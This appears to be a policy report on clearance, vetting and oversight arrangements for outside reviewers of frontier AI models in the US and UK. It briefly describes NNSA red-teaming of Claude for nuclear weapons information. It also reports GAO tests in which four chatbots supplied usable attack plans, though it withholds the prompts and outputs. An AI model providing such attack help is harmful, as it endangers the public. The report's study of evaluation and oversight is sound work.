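Some of the secrecy around the order does not involve classification. The order requires a classified benchmark but does not classify the voluntary framework, so a clearance would not entitle a reviewer to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). At an early-August meeting, officials did not let company representatives scan or photograph the framework, according to Axios'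 *Scoop* (9 September 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models or trusted partners the framework covered. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit in the dispute, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

### The nuclear tests of Anthropic's models

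The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since April 2024. Its experts first tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Exclusive* (2024). The arrangement let government specialists test the model using knowledge they could not share with the company.

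After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

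Testing the classifier raised another secrecy problem, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial prompts, modelled on examples from the NNSA, and ran them through the classifier. The agency checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300.

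In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. An uncleared reader can work out from these figures that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a set of about 300 would have contained only around 80 harmless ones. With so few, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 4%. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, and Anthropic did find false alarms after deployment, when the classifier flagged conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarised groups of flagged conversations, correctly classified these as harmless.

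No one can tell from the published figures whether the NNSA's list leaves out an important warning sign. To check, a reviewer would need access to the relevant nuclear secrets and the agency's permission to use them for that purpose. She could then examine the list, but she would still need Anthropic's agreement to see users' conversations and the classifier's design.

### Unclassified summaries

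An agency can release the part of a classified assessment that does not need protection. Executive Order 13526 requires officials, "whenever practicable", to move classified material into an addendum when it makes up only a small part of a document, or to write a version at the lowest possible classification level. Anthropic, for example, could build a safeguard from the NNSA's shareable list without receiving the underlying secrets.

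Executive Order 14409 does not require an unclassified summary of model assessments, even for Congress. Hickok criticises this omission and notes reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. De Mooy proposes a middle course in which officials would publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. This follows the example of export controls, for which the government has long published technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, but kept its assessment methods secret. The Federation of American Scientists article proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for selecting the trusted partners.

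With a public threshold, developers would know when to expect a review, but they could not tell whether the NSA had scored a model correctly. To show that, a summary would need to describe the kinds of task, the test conditions and how sure the assessors were. Publishing more detail would make the result easier to check but also easier for an attacker to exploit.

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its staff had secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by asking for help with bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four supplied information that could be used in an attack, and that experts confirmed the plans were viable. For safety reasons, the GAO withheld its prompts, the instructions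 the models gave and which model produced which plan. Readers of the public version can see how serious the problem is, but they cannot repeat the tests or tell which developer's safeguards need the most work.

A cleared outside reviewer could make such summaries more trustworthy by reading the full assessment and telling the public whether the summary is fair. METR did something similar when it assessed the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report. For a classified assessment, the agency would have to give the reviewer access and let her publish her verdict, even if it is unfavourable.

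## Sponsorship and facility clearance for nonprofits and universities

An outside reviewer in the United States may need more than a sponsor to get a clearance. If she does classified work as an employee of a nonprofit or university under contract, her employer also needs a facility clearance, even if she reads the files only in a government building.

The rules are in part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government wrote them mainly for defence contractors. A small AI evaluation group can meet them, but foreign donors and foreign board members can delay its clearance for months.

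### Who can sponsor a reviewer

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the facility clearance system for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. Organisations, like individuals, cannot apply for their own clearance, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Only a government agency that needs the work or a contractor that already holds a facility clearance can sponsor an organisation for one.

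The rules tie a clearance to a particular government job. A contractor must show that access is essential to a classified contract and keep its requests to the minimum number of people. The eCFR text forbids requests made to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A nonprofit therefore cannot get ten experts cleared in advance in case a serious AI incident produces classified evidence. It has to wait for the contract, and the investigation may have started by then.

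A cleared AI developer could in principle sponsor a nonprofit as its subcontractor on classified work, but the nonprofit would then depend on the company it reviews for both its contract and its clearance. A government agency is a better sponsor for reviewers who have to criticise developers.

A nonprofit also cannot market itself as cleared. The rules bar contractors from using a facility clearance "for advertising or promotional purposes", although they may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. An organisation's clearance is therefore less likely to reassure several developers at once.

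### Steps to a facility clearance

1. An agency establishes that the organisation needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose.
2. The sponsor asks DCSA to begin. It can do so during bidding if the bidders themselves need access.
3. The organisation shows that it exists under US law, is located in the United States and has a record of integrity in its business dealings.
4. It names a senior manager, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. Except in exceptional circumstances all three must be US citizens, and each needs a clearance at the facility's level. One employee can hold more than one of these posts.
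5. DCSA reviews foreign ownership, control or influence, using a form on which the organisation declares its foreign interests.
6. If the organisation wants to store classified material, DCSA separately approves its arrangements for protecting it. Classified computers need their own authorisation and a trained manager.

Other people with power over the organisation, such as board members, go on a list of key managers. DCSA decides which of them need a clearance. The board can pass a resolution that formally excludes the rest from classified information.

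DCSA does not currently publish an average time for the whole process. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide on a job board for cleared workers, reports that the agency says it cannot give a timeline because too many things vary. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the organisation has 20 days to send its documents and 45 days to submit its managers' investigation requests and fingerprints.

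As a rough guide, DCSA's *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance* (2020) put the average time to get a facility clearance at 180 days and said that resolving foreign influence could take about a year. DCSA has since set targets of 14 days to vet 90% of complete packages, 30 days to vet the rest, and an average of 45 days to resolve foreign influence. No published results show whether the agency meets these targets.

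Jones reports that DCSA returns 67% of the 1,500 to 1,700 application packages it receives each year because something is missing or incomplete. Common faults include vague answers about foreign contracts and lists of managers that contradict the organisation's governing documents. A nonprofit that had tested models for UK AISI would need to explain that contract carefully.

DCSA charges no processing fee and pays for the investigations. The organisation pays for its security officer's time, staff training, an insider threat programme and any secure space. It must also inspect itself at least once a year. For a group of 30 people, these costs could matter more than a fee would.

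DCSA then conducts its own inspections. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that the agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and recorded 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025. Many facilities hold nothing classified on site, and a central office created in 2019 was meant to relieve DCSA's regional staff by handling lower-risk oversight, but DCSA staff in all 12 of GAO's focus groups said the office had too few people.

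### A 30-person nonprofit

Suppose a nonprofit tests AI models for hacking skills and CAISI wants it to help write a test classified as Secret. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. One of its seven directors is a British citizen, a private British foundation supplies 40% of its income, and most of its staff work from home.

It passes the early steps because CAISI needs the work and can act as sponsor. Its American chief executive becomes the senior manager, and its head of operations becomes the security officer and insider threat official. Both people apply for clearances.

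The British director complicates the facility clearance but probably won't prevent it, because the board can exclude her by resolution if DCSA agrees. The resolution must state that she will not have classified information and that her position would not let her harm the organisation's performance of classified contracts. Exclusion is easier to defend for one director out of seven than for a chair who hires and dismisses the chief executive.

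The application stalls on the British foundation's money. The foundation owns no part of the nonprofit, but someone who pays 40% of the bills could influence its decisions. If DCSA finds that the nonprofit is under foreign influence, it is ineligible until it satisfies the agency that it has dealt with the problem. The arrangements that contractors use for foreign shareholders, such as handing their votes to cleared Americans, do not fit a donor. For influence unrelated to ownership, the eCFR text offers other measures. The nonprofit could:

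- replace some of the foreign income or show that it could survive without it
- change the grant agreement to remove any control over its work
- put its classified work in a separate unit
- create a board committee to oversee that work

Changing the grant agreement and separating the unit would probably cost the least. Replacing the income would take longer and could create a different conflict if the new money came from AI companies or their shareholders.

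Another option is to set up a separate subsidiary for government work. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* says some organisations do this. DCSA would still consider whether the parent needed a clearance. The subsidiary would need its own people and money, so this makes more sense for a nonprofit that expects several classified contracts.

If an organisation's foreign influence cannot be resolved, CAISI could ask for a limited facility clearance. This covers one narrowly defined contract, and DCSA will confirm it only to the agency that asked. In such cases, it is reserved for exceptional circumstances in which access is essential to the contract. The foreign country normally needs an industrial security agreement with the United States, which the UK has. Some key managers can then be citizens of that country if its government vouches for them, but the security officer cannot.

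Remote work does not prevent a facility clearance, but staff cannot take classified material home. The cheapest option is for the nonprofit to store no classified material and send a few people to CAISI's secure rooms, where the agency's own security procedures apply. Perhaps five of the 30 staff would get clearances. The other 25 could not check their colleagues' classified findings, a serious loss for an organisation whose value depends on technical review. When the nonprofit no longer needs access, DCSA can end the facility clearance, and the nonprofit may have to start the process again for a new contract.

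### Facility clearance in the UK

The UK version is called Facility Security Clearance, though many people still use its old name, List X. As in the United States, an organisation cannot apply by itself. A government contracting authority or an existing contractor sponsors the organisation, which appoints a security controller and a board member responsible for security.

The main difference from the United States is that British organisations generally need a facility clearance only to hold material marked Secret or above on their own premises. If staff of a British nonprofit read Secret files at UK AISI's offices, they would need personal vetting, but their employer would not normally need a facility clearance. In the United States, the employer would need one.

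### Why universities keep classified work off campus

Universities can hold facility clearances, and those that do often pass a resolution excluding most of their trustees from access to classified information. Many others refuse classified research on campus because it conflicts with how they teach and publish. A doctoral student cannot publicly defend a classified thesis, foreign students usually cannot join the project, and colleagues without clearances cannot check the results.

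Stanford University's policy on openness in research bars research that requires secrecy, with limited exceptions. The ban covers projects whose funding documents cannot be published freely and those whose sponsors can delay publication for longer than they need to check for their own confidential information. It also covers projects in which people without access to confidential data could not participate fully in the intellectual work.

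These conditions apply whether or not a government has classified anything. A Stanford team that read a developer's training data under a strict confidentiality agreement could therefore be restricted by the same policy as a team working for the NSA. Private contracts avoid the facility clearance process but not a university's objections to secrecy.

Some universities put classified work in separate institutions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department away from its main campus, and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute. Academics elsewhere can sometimes do classified work as individuals, if their university's rules on outside employment allow it.

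### Ways round a facility clearance

A reviewer can get a clearance through another organisation, which spares her own employer the facility clearance process.

| Route | Who requests the clearance | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant to a cleared contractor | The contractor | She can see classified material only on the contractor's premises or on authorised visits |
| Consultant to an agency | The agency, under its own procedures | The agency defines the task |
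| Temporary government appointment | The agency | A "special government employee" can serve for at most 130 days in a year and must follow federal ethics rules |
| Advisory committee membership | The agency the committee advises | The agency decides what the committee sees and need not take its advice |
| Secondment to an agency | The agency | Usually up to two years, with a possible extension; nonprofits must meet eligibility conditions |
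| Job at a federally funded research centre | The centre | The centre's agreement with its government sponsor restricts outside work |

If an expert is needed for only one classified test, the simplest route is probably for her to become a consultant to the agency. The industrial security rules do not apply to agency consultants, so her nonprofit's donors and directors do not delay the process. If she instead works as a self-employed consultant to a contractor, DCSA may decide that she needs a facility clearance.

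A temporary appointment or secondment gives a reviewer more time and closer contact with officials, but she acts for the government while it lasts. An advisory committee lets her keep her normal job, but it is better suited to questions such as whether a test covers the right threats than to work that requires running a model for weeks.

All these routes clear a person but not her organisation, so she cannot take classified notes back to the nonprofit, ask an uncleared colleague to check her calculations or use the material in the nonprofit's next report. If a review needs a team with its own computers, clearing one member as a consultant will not be enough.

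### Federally funded research centres

Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal would use organisations that already have cleared teams. It names four candidates: Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, the nonprofit MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reproduces the proposal in full.

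Under the plan, government agencies would still write the classified benchmark that Executive Order 14409 requires. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of the centres. The centre would test it on isolated computers and report, for each threshold, whether the model exceeded it, fell short of it or could not be judged. The NSA director would then make the final decision.

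Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would begin with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, which works out at roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million each in later years. The work would take an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years, a figure Liu calls "very general and hypothetical". That is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from its centres each year.

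The proposal avoids the problems that would stall the hypothetical nonprofit, because the centres are already cleared. It also separates the people who run the tests from the officials who decide what the results mean. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, in which outside assessors report to officials who make the final decision. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a company can see what it has to meet and dispute a finding, whereas a developer that failed a classified benchmark might never learn why.

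The centres are not independent of the government, even though they take no money from developers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centre, pay for the work and receive the report. Federal rules require these centres to operate with "objectivity and independence" but also to disclose their activities fully to their sponsor. The Center for Communications and Computing would have the most obvious conflict because it would be checking models for the NSA, which sponsors it and makes the final decision.

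Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would improve on the current system. This is probably right for technical errors. A centre's scientists would keep full records of their tests, so an official who ignored a clear result would be contradicting written evidence. The argument is less convincing for political pressure or a badly designed threshold. The centre would test against the benchmark it was given, its report would be classified, and the proposal gives it no right to tell Congress or the public if the NSA director overruled it. METR's agreement with Anthropic is stronger on this point because METR can publicly object to a redaction.

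Hickok argues that this kind of secrecy, under an intelligence agency, damages trust both in the United States and abroad. Foreign governments in particular may see little difference between a verdict from the NSA and one from a laboratory funded by the Defense Department. Sending each report to the NSA and the relevant congressional committees at the same time would give the centres some protection without making the benchmark public.

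A civilian sponsor is another possibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded centre under the Commerce Department. That would remove the Defense Department from the chain, but the laboratory would also help promote exports, so it might be reluctant to embarrass American companies. Liu rejects the existing Commerce Department option, CAISI, because it has too little money and staff to test models within 30 days and the order keeps authority with national security agencies.

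The centres could find it harder to hire staff than to find buildings. They have experience in AI and cybersecurity, but Liu's budget includes money for initial hiring, and they would compete with AI companies for the same people. Anton Leicht proposes instead turning existing evaluation groups into research centres, which would bring in that expertise. But the limits on outside work could force a group such as METR to give up some of its contracts with developers and lose the access to internal files that makes its reviews useful. Liu's centres would test a model against a government benchmark and would not examine a developer's incident records or how well it monitors its own models.

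## How long a clearance takes

A reviewer who has found a sponsor still has to wait for the government to vet her. For contractor employees, an initial clearance takes on average 243 days for Top Secret and 197 days for Secret. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported these figures in September 2026 from a DCSA official's presentation to industry representatives. The government's quarterly reports give much shorter times, including one of 57 days for Top Secret, mainly because they count different cases or only part of the process.

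### Initiation, investigation and adjudication

In the initiation phase, before the investigation and adjudication, the sponsor checks the applicant's questionnaire and sends it to the investigating agency.

The table compares the contractor figures with a government-wide breakdown by the Performance Accountability Council. The contractor figures average every case, while the government-wide figures leave out the slowest 10%.

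| Phase (days) | Top Secret, contractors, reported September 2026 | Top Secret, whole government, July–September 2025 | Secret, contractors, reported September 2026 | Secret, whole government, July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 12 | 21 | 4 |
| Investigation | 97 | 168 | 59 | 68 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 40 | 117 | 37 |
| Total | 243 | 220 | 197 | 109 |

Adjudication is now the longest phase for contractors, and hiring more investigators would do little to shorten that phase. DCSA plans to make its adjudicators more productive by sorting cases by risk and providing better software. Sponsors can avoid some delay by catching problems such as missing fingerprints before they submit an application. Investigating agencies returned 2.9% of applications in spring 2026 because of such problems, and a returned case takes an average of 12.5 days to fix.

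### Why published figures disagree

Most official figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases, a method Congress established in 2004. They leave out the applicants whose cases are hardest to resolve, and an AI researcher with many foreign colleagues could easily be one of them. The Performance Accountability Council began counting all cases in its report for April to June 2026, which raised DCSA's reported average for a Top Secret investigation from 67 days to 82.

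| Measure | Period | Cases counted | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, contractors | Reported September 2026 | All | 243 | 197 |
| Whole process, government-wide | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 | 85 |
| Whole process, government-wide, projected | April–June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 146 | 82 |
| DCSA investigation only | April–June 2026 | All | 82 | 57 |
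| DCSA investigation only | April–June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 67 | 49 |
| Preliminary determination, which lets some people start work early | April–June 2026 | Agencies that reported | 24 | 11 |

The official figures group cases by risk, so "Top Secret" here includes some high-risk jobs that involve no classified information. They also combine government staff with contractors.

The official reports support the contractor figures for investigation times. DCSA's averages across all its cases, 82 days for Top Secret and 57 for Secret, are fairly close to the 97 and 59 days reported for contractors. But the quarterly reports do not give a total for contractors alone or one that includes the slowest cases, so they cannot be used to confirm the 243-day figure.

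Most of the gap seems to come from adjudication. Contractors may wait longer than government staff for a decision, or a few very old cases may be raising the average. Until officials publish a breakdown, a nonprofit should plan for eight months. An agency that takes on a reviewer as its own consultant might expect a wait closer to the government-wide figure.

Officials also revise the numbers without explanation. Jones found in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council first put the average Secret clearance for October to December 2025 at 104 days and later at 92. She also noted that the council's figures of 148 and 85 days for January to March 2026 first appeared as projections. The next report repeated them unchanged, so they may still be estimates.

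The 57-day figure has a similar problem. The Performance Accountability Council reported it as the average length of a Top Secret investigation in January to March 2026, but its next report gave the average for that quarter as 90 days. The earlier report described the speed reached "by the end of the quarter", so the 57 days may reflect only the last few weeks.

### Pending cases

The number of unfinished investigations is an early sign of where waiting times are heading. DCSA's pending cases fell from about 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 100,696 at the end of March 2026. The council credits DCSA's efforts to work more efficiently but gives few details. The end of routine reinvestigations does not explain the fall, because the count has covered only initial cases since 2022. Cuts to the federal workforce in 2025 may have helped by reducing the number of new applicants.

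The government-wide average time for a Top Secret clearance peaked at 220 days in the summer of 2025, when the number of pending cases was already falling. Clearing a backlog can make the process look slower for a while, because an old case enters the average only when officials close it. The same effect could partly explain the long adjudication times for contractors.

The backlog has since started growing again. For April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's main report put it at 121,000 cases, but the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* put it at more than 152,000. The council does not explain the difference.

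Part of the growth comes from continuous vetting alerts that need an investigator. These cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, so new applicants now compete with existing clearance holders for investigators' time. The armed forces and other agencies also sent more requests, and ClearanceJobs reports higher demand from contractors since February. DCSA had expected the backlog to fall below 100,000 by the end of September. The council warned that the increase could slow investigations in the coming quarters.

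### GAO's findings on targets, data and software

*Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's 2026 testimony for GAO, reports that the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. Agencies had also missed their goals for Secret and Top Secret investigations since 2021. The council's newer target for the whole Top Secret process is 75 days. No law sets a deadline, because Congress repealed the old 60-day standard in 2023 and, as Jones notes, did not replace it with another number.

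GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 42 statistics on clearance timeliness from seven agencies and found 36 of them inaccurate. GAO did not choose the agencies at random, so the error rate across the government could be different.

Most of the errors came from one mistake in DCSA's calculations. DCSA should have removed the slowest 10% of cases overall and averaged each phase over the remaining cases. It also removed the slowest 10% within each phase, which made each average too low. At the General Services Administration, for example, initiation appeared to take 28 days when the correct figure was 36. The mistake affected figures for 95% of the clearances completed across the government and made the Defense Department appear to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed.

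DCSA corrected the method for data collected from October 2024, so the 2025 and 2026 figures should not contain this error. But GAO also found that officials started counting only when an applicant submitted her questionnaire, so the reported times left out the time she spent filling it in or correcting it, which could be as much as 15 days. Officials planned to include this time from fiscal year 2026.

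The Defense Department began developing new software, the National Background Investigation Services system, in 2016 to speed up the process. It expected to finish in 2019 but now aims to finish by September 2027. The department spent $2.4 billion through fiscal year 2024 on the new system and the older systems it will replace, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO considers the latest cost estimate reliable but not the schedule.

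The delay matters for contractors because officials want the system to approve simple cases automatically, leaving adjudicators more time for difficult ones. In all, 34 agencies already used some automation to approve more than 102,000 cases in 2025.

GAO (2026) reported in July that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearance policy, had carried out only one of the 14 priority recommendations that GAO identified in May 2025. Not all 14 concerned vetting, but GAO still listed vetting as an area needing urgent attention.

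### Starting work before the final decision

Officials make a preliminary determination by checking sources such as fingerprints and the applicant's questionnaire, and the applicant can start work while the investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted can start this way. But only about half of agencies supplied data, and the council says agencies measure the times inconsistently.

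A reviewer who joins CAISI could therefore begin unclassified work, such as building test software, within weeks. A preliminary determination alone does not give her a clearance, so the classified part of the test would have to wait.

Contractors' employees can get temporary eligibility for classified information, often called an interim clearance. Jones sets out the rules, which make it less useful for AI testing than it sounds:

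- The government can grant it only if nothing in the applicant's record raises doubts about her.
- It normally lasts for up to a year.
- A temporary Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, so a reviewer could not use it to see secret nuclear weapons designs.
- The agency that controls compartmented intelligence decides whether to accept it.
- The government can withdraw it without giving her a right to appeal.

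Withdrawal could also affect her employer. If she holds one of the management posts that the facility clearance depends on, the nonprofit could lose its own temporary approval unless it removes her. This is a greater risk for a group of 30 people than for a large defence company with several cleared managers. Officials do not publish how long it takes to get temporary eligibility.

CISA, one of the agencies that Executive Order 14409 made responsible for the classified cyber benchmark, still has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If CISA cannot clear its own recruits quickly, it may be reluctant to spend time sponsoring outside reviewers.

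### Polygraphs and compartmented information

Compartmented intelligence can make the wait longer, because it needs separate approval. Jones found no published figures for how long those approvals take.

Some intelligence agencies, including the NSA, also require many of their staff and contractors to take a polygraph test. Applicants have to wait for an appointment, and may need another if the result is unclear. A reviewer who needs to see the most sensitive parts of the NSA's cyber benchmark could therefore wait longer than 243 days, but there is no reliable average for the extra time.

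### Waiting times in the UK

UK Security Vetting, the government body that handles most British clearances, has aimed to complete most Security Check cases within 25 days and most Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. These targets are shorter than average American clearance times, but targets and averages are not directly comparable. A backlog after the pandemic pushed many Developed Vetting cases well past the target. UK AISI should therefore allow more than three months for a new reviewer who needs regular access to Top Secret material.

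### A 243-day wait and a 30-day window

Suppose a developer lends the government an unreleased model on 1 December 2026 for a review of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409. The NSA realises it needs an outside expert in industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories, and a contractor applies for her Top Secret clearance the same day. The review ends on 31 December, but if her case takes the average time, she won't get her clearance until 1 August 2027.

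To have her ready for the first day of the review, the contractor would have had to apply by 2 April 2026, about two months before the president issued the order. Even if the government met its 75-day target, she would not be cleared until mid-February. If she received a preliminary determination in 24 days, the recent average, she would have six days left and could do only unclassified work.

The model she was meant to test would probably no longer be the most capable one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a capabilities index, and models have led it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, about five models would take the lead during her 243-day wait. Her expertise would still be useful, but she could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

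### Keeping 30 reviewers cleared

To avoid delays, the government could clear reviewers before it needs them. Suppose it wants 30 cleared reviewers at all times and each serves for 24 months. On average, 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25 reviewers leave each month, so 1.25 new people have to start the clearance process each month to replace them. If a clearance takes eight months, an average of 1.25 × 8 = 10 people will be waiting at any time.

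The government therefore needs one person in the queue for every three at work, and this assumes that everyone who applies succeeds. If 10% of applicants withdraw or fail at the end of the process, about 11 people have to be waiting. The result also depends heavily on how long reviewers stay:

| Average clearance time | People waiting if reviewers serve 24 months | People waiting if reviewers serve 12 months |
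|---|---|---|
| 75 days (the government's Top Secret target) | 3 | 6 |
| 146 days (the projected government-wide average) | 6 | 12 |
| 243 days (the contractor average) | 10 | 20 |

Longer service would shrink the queue, but experts might be less willing to leave their jobs for it. The government would also have to stagger the first applications, because if all 30 reviewers started on the same day, they would all finish two years later.

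A standing pool of cleared experts would remove most of the delay at the start of a review. Moving a cleared person to another organisation within the Defense Department takes a day or two, according to the council, but an unresolved continuous vetting alert can delay the move. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports a contractor's complaint that such alerts had stopped employees from moving to new programmes. The Department of Homeland Security took an average of 13 days to review its alerts, which is nearly half the length of a 30-day review.

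The pool would also need enough work, because contractors cannot have people cleared just to keep them in reserve. A government agency or a federally funded research centre with a steady flow of tests would therefore be a better sponsor than a nonprofit.

Even then, the agency would have to guess eight months ahead which skills it will need. A pool of hacking specialists would not help much with an unexpected question about biological weapons. The agency could recruit a wider range of experts, but some would have little to do for months. They might lose touch with the newest models unless they kept their outside jobs, and jobs at AI companies could create conflicts of interest.

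The pool would not give reviewers access to developers' own files, and they may get that access faster through private contracts. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised access to outside evaluators, and Transluce's assessment at OpenAI was due to start in early December, less than three months later. A reviewer who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day of Altman's promise would get it in May 2027 if it took the average time.

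## Citizenship rules and the number of AI experts who can be cleared

Many AI experts cannot get a US security clearance because only American citizens are eligible. About 30% of computer scientists who work in the United States and hold US doctorates are not citizens. The UK has no general citizenship rule for vetting and looks mainly at how long an applicant has lived in the country.

The citizenship rule is probably not the main limit on the number of American reviewers. Experts also have to want a clearance and have a job that leaves them free to use it.

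### The US rule and its exception

*Executive Order 12968* (1995) allows agencies to grant eligibility for classified information only to US citizens, apart from a narrow exception for limited access. Permanent residents do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country. Like SEAD 4, the order covers outside consultants and grantees as well as staff.

Naturalised citizens are eligible on the same terms as citizens by birth. The order prohibits discrimination by national origin, but it also requires "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion", so officials can still examine an applicant's foreign ties.

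A non-citizen can sometimes get a limited access authorisation, which is not a clearance. Under the order, an agency can grant one only if:

- it has compelling reasons connected with its mission
- the person has special expertise
- she needs access for a specific programme, project, contract or grant
- the US government could release information at that level to her country of citizenship
- investigators can properly examine the previous ten years of her life

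An agency head can make exceptions to serve substantial national security interests. The Defense Department is stricter. Under a department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), a non-citizen can get an authorisation only if no citizen with the same skill has a clearance or could get one. The authorisation can go no higher than Secret, and the non-citizen cannot have interim access.

DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* sets out the steps for contractors. The contractor first needs an export licence or an official's written decision about disclosing the information. A senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the request, and the contractor needs an approved plan for controlling access to its technology. The applicant then goes through the investigation normally used for Top Secret, although she can see nothing above Secret. The authorisation ends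 with the project, and DCSA treats any access the authorisation doesn't cover as a compromise of classified information.

A British hacking expert at a Californian nonprofit might qualify to help with one Secret test, but a Chinese citizen with the same skills almost certainly would not, because the United States is unlikely to release such information to China. Neither could see a Top Secret benchmark as a defence contractor's employee, or join a 30-day model review at short notice.

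No recent public figure shows how many people hold these authorisations. The conditions suggest that there are few.

### Dual citizens and applicants with foreign ties

Under the adjudicative guidelines in SEAD 4, dual citizenship does not by itself disqualify an American. Officials look for conduct that shows a preference for the other country, such as serving in its government or armed forces, and for attempts to hide a foreign passport.

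Officials assess an applicant's relatives abroad under the foreign influence guideline. A researcher with parents in Toronto will usually have an easier time than one with parents in Beijing, because officials consider whether the relatives' government is known to target Americans for secrets. An applicant can address the concern by showing that her ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that she would put U.S. interests first.

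The guideline on outside activities can apply to research ties. It covers paid or volunteer work for any foreign organisation, and for American organisations that publish on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. An AI policy nonprofit could be one of these, so a reviewer may have to report her work for her own employer. Officials then decide whether that work conflicts with her security duties, and she can often resolve the concern by disclosing it or giving it up.

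Refusals are rare overall. In March 2026 Perry Russell-Hunter, director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, said that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). But that figure includes people who already held clearances, and he did not break it down by foreign ties. The rate could be much lower for new applicants with close family in China.

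Applicants can challenge a refusal. The executive order entitles them to a written explanation, a lawyer at their own expense and an appeal, although an agency head can withhold these procedures to protect national security. Russell-Hunter's office also checks the government's written reasons before a contractor's clearance is refused or revoked. Over the previous year it reviewed 1,024 of these and rejected 90, or nearly 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate, so an initial finding against a reviewer may be unsound.

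Checking records and contacts abroad probably makes clearance take longer, but nobody outside the government can say by how much because officials do not publish waiting times by applicants' foreign ties.

### The UK's residence rule

The first requirement for British vetting is residence, not citizenship. The guideline is three years in the UK for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so that investigators have enough records to examine. Departments can be flexible about these periods.

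An Indian researcher who has lived in London for six years could therefore get Security Check clearance and read Secret files. If she had spent those years in San Francisco instead, she would be ineligible for a US clearance. The British rule can also exclude British citizens. A citizen who has just returned from a decade at an American AI company may have too little recent UK residence for Developed Vetting.

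Nationality rules apply to particular posts. Most civil service jobs are open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, and to many Europeans with settled status. American and Chinese citizens usually need a special exemption. The civil service reserves some sensitive posts for UK nationals, and the intelligence agencies hire only British citizens. An outside reviewer on contract is not a civil servant, but if she is not British, she may still be unable to read documents that their authors have restricted to British readers.

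### Foreign-born researchers and non-citizens

Studies of AI talent often report the share of researchers who come from abroad. That figure overstates the share who cannot get a US clearance, because many have become citizens. About 60% of foreign-born workers in science, engineering and related jobs in the United States are citizens, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES).

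The best-known studies of leading researchers do not record citizenship. They sample authors of papers at NeurIPS, a selective machine learning conference, and use the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 authors from 2019. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the think tank MacroPolo, covers the 2022 conference.

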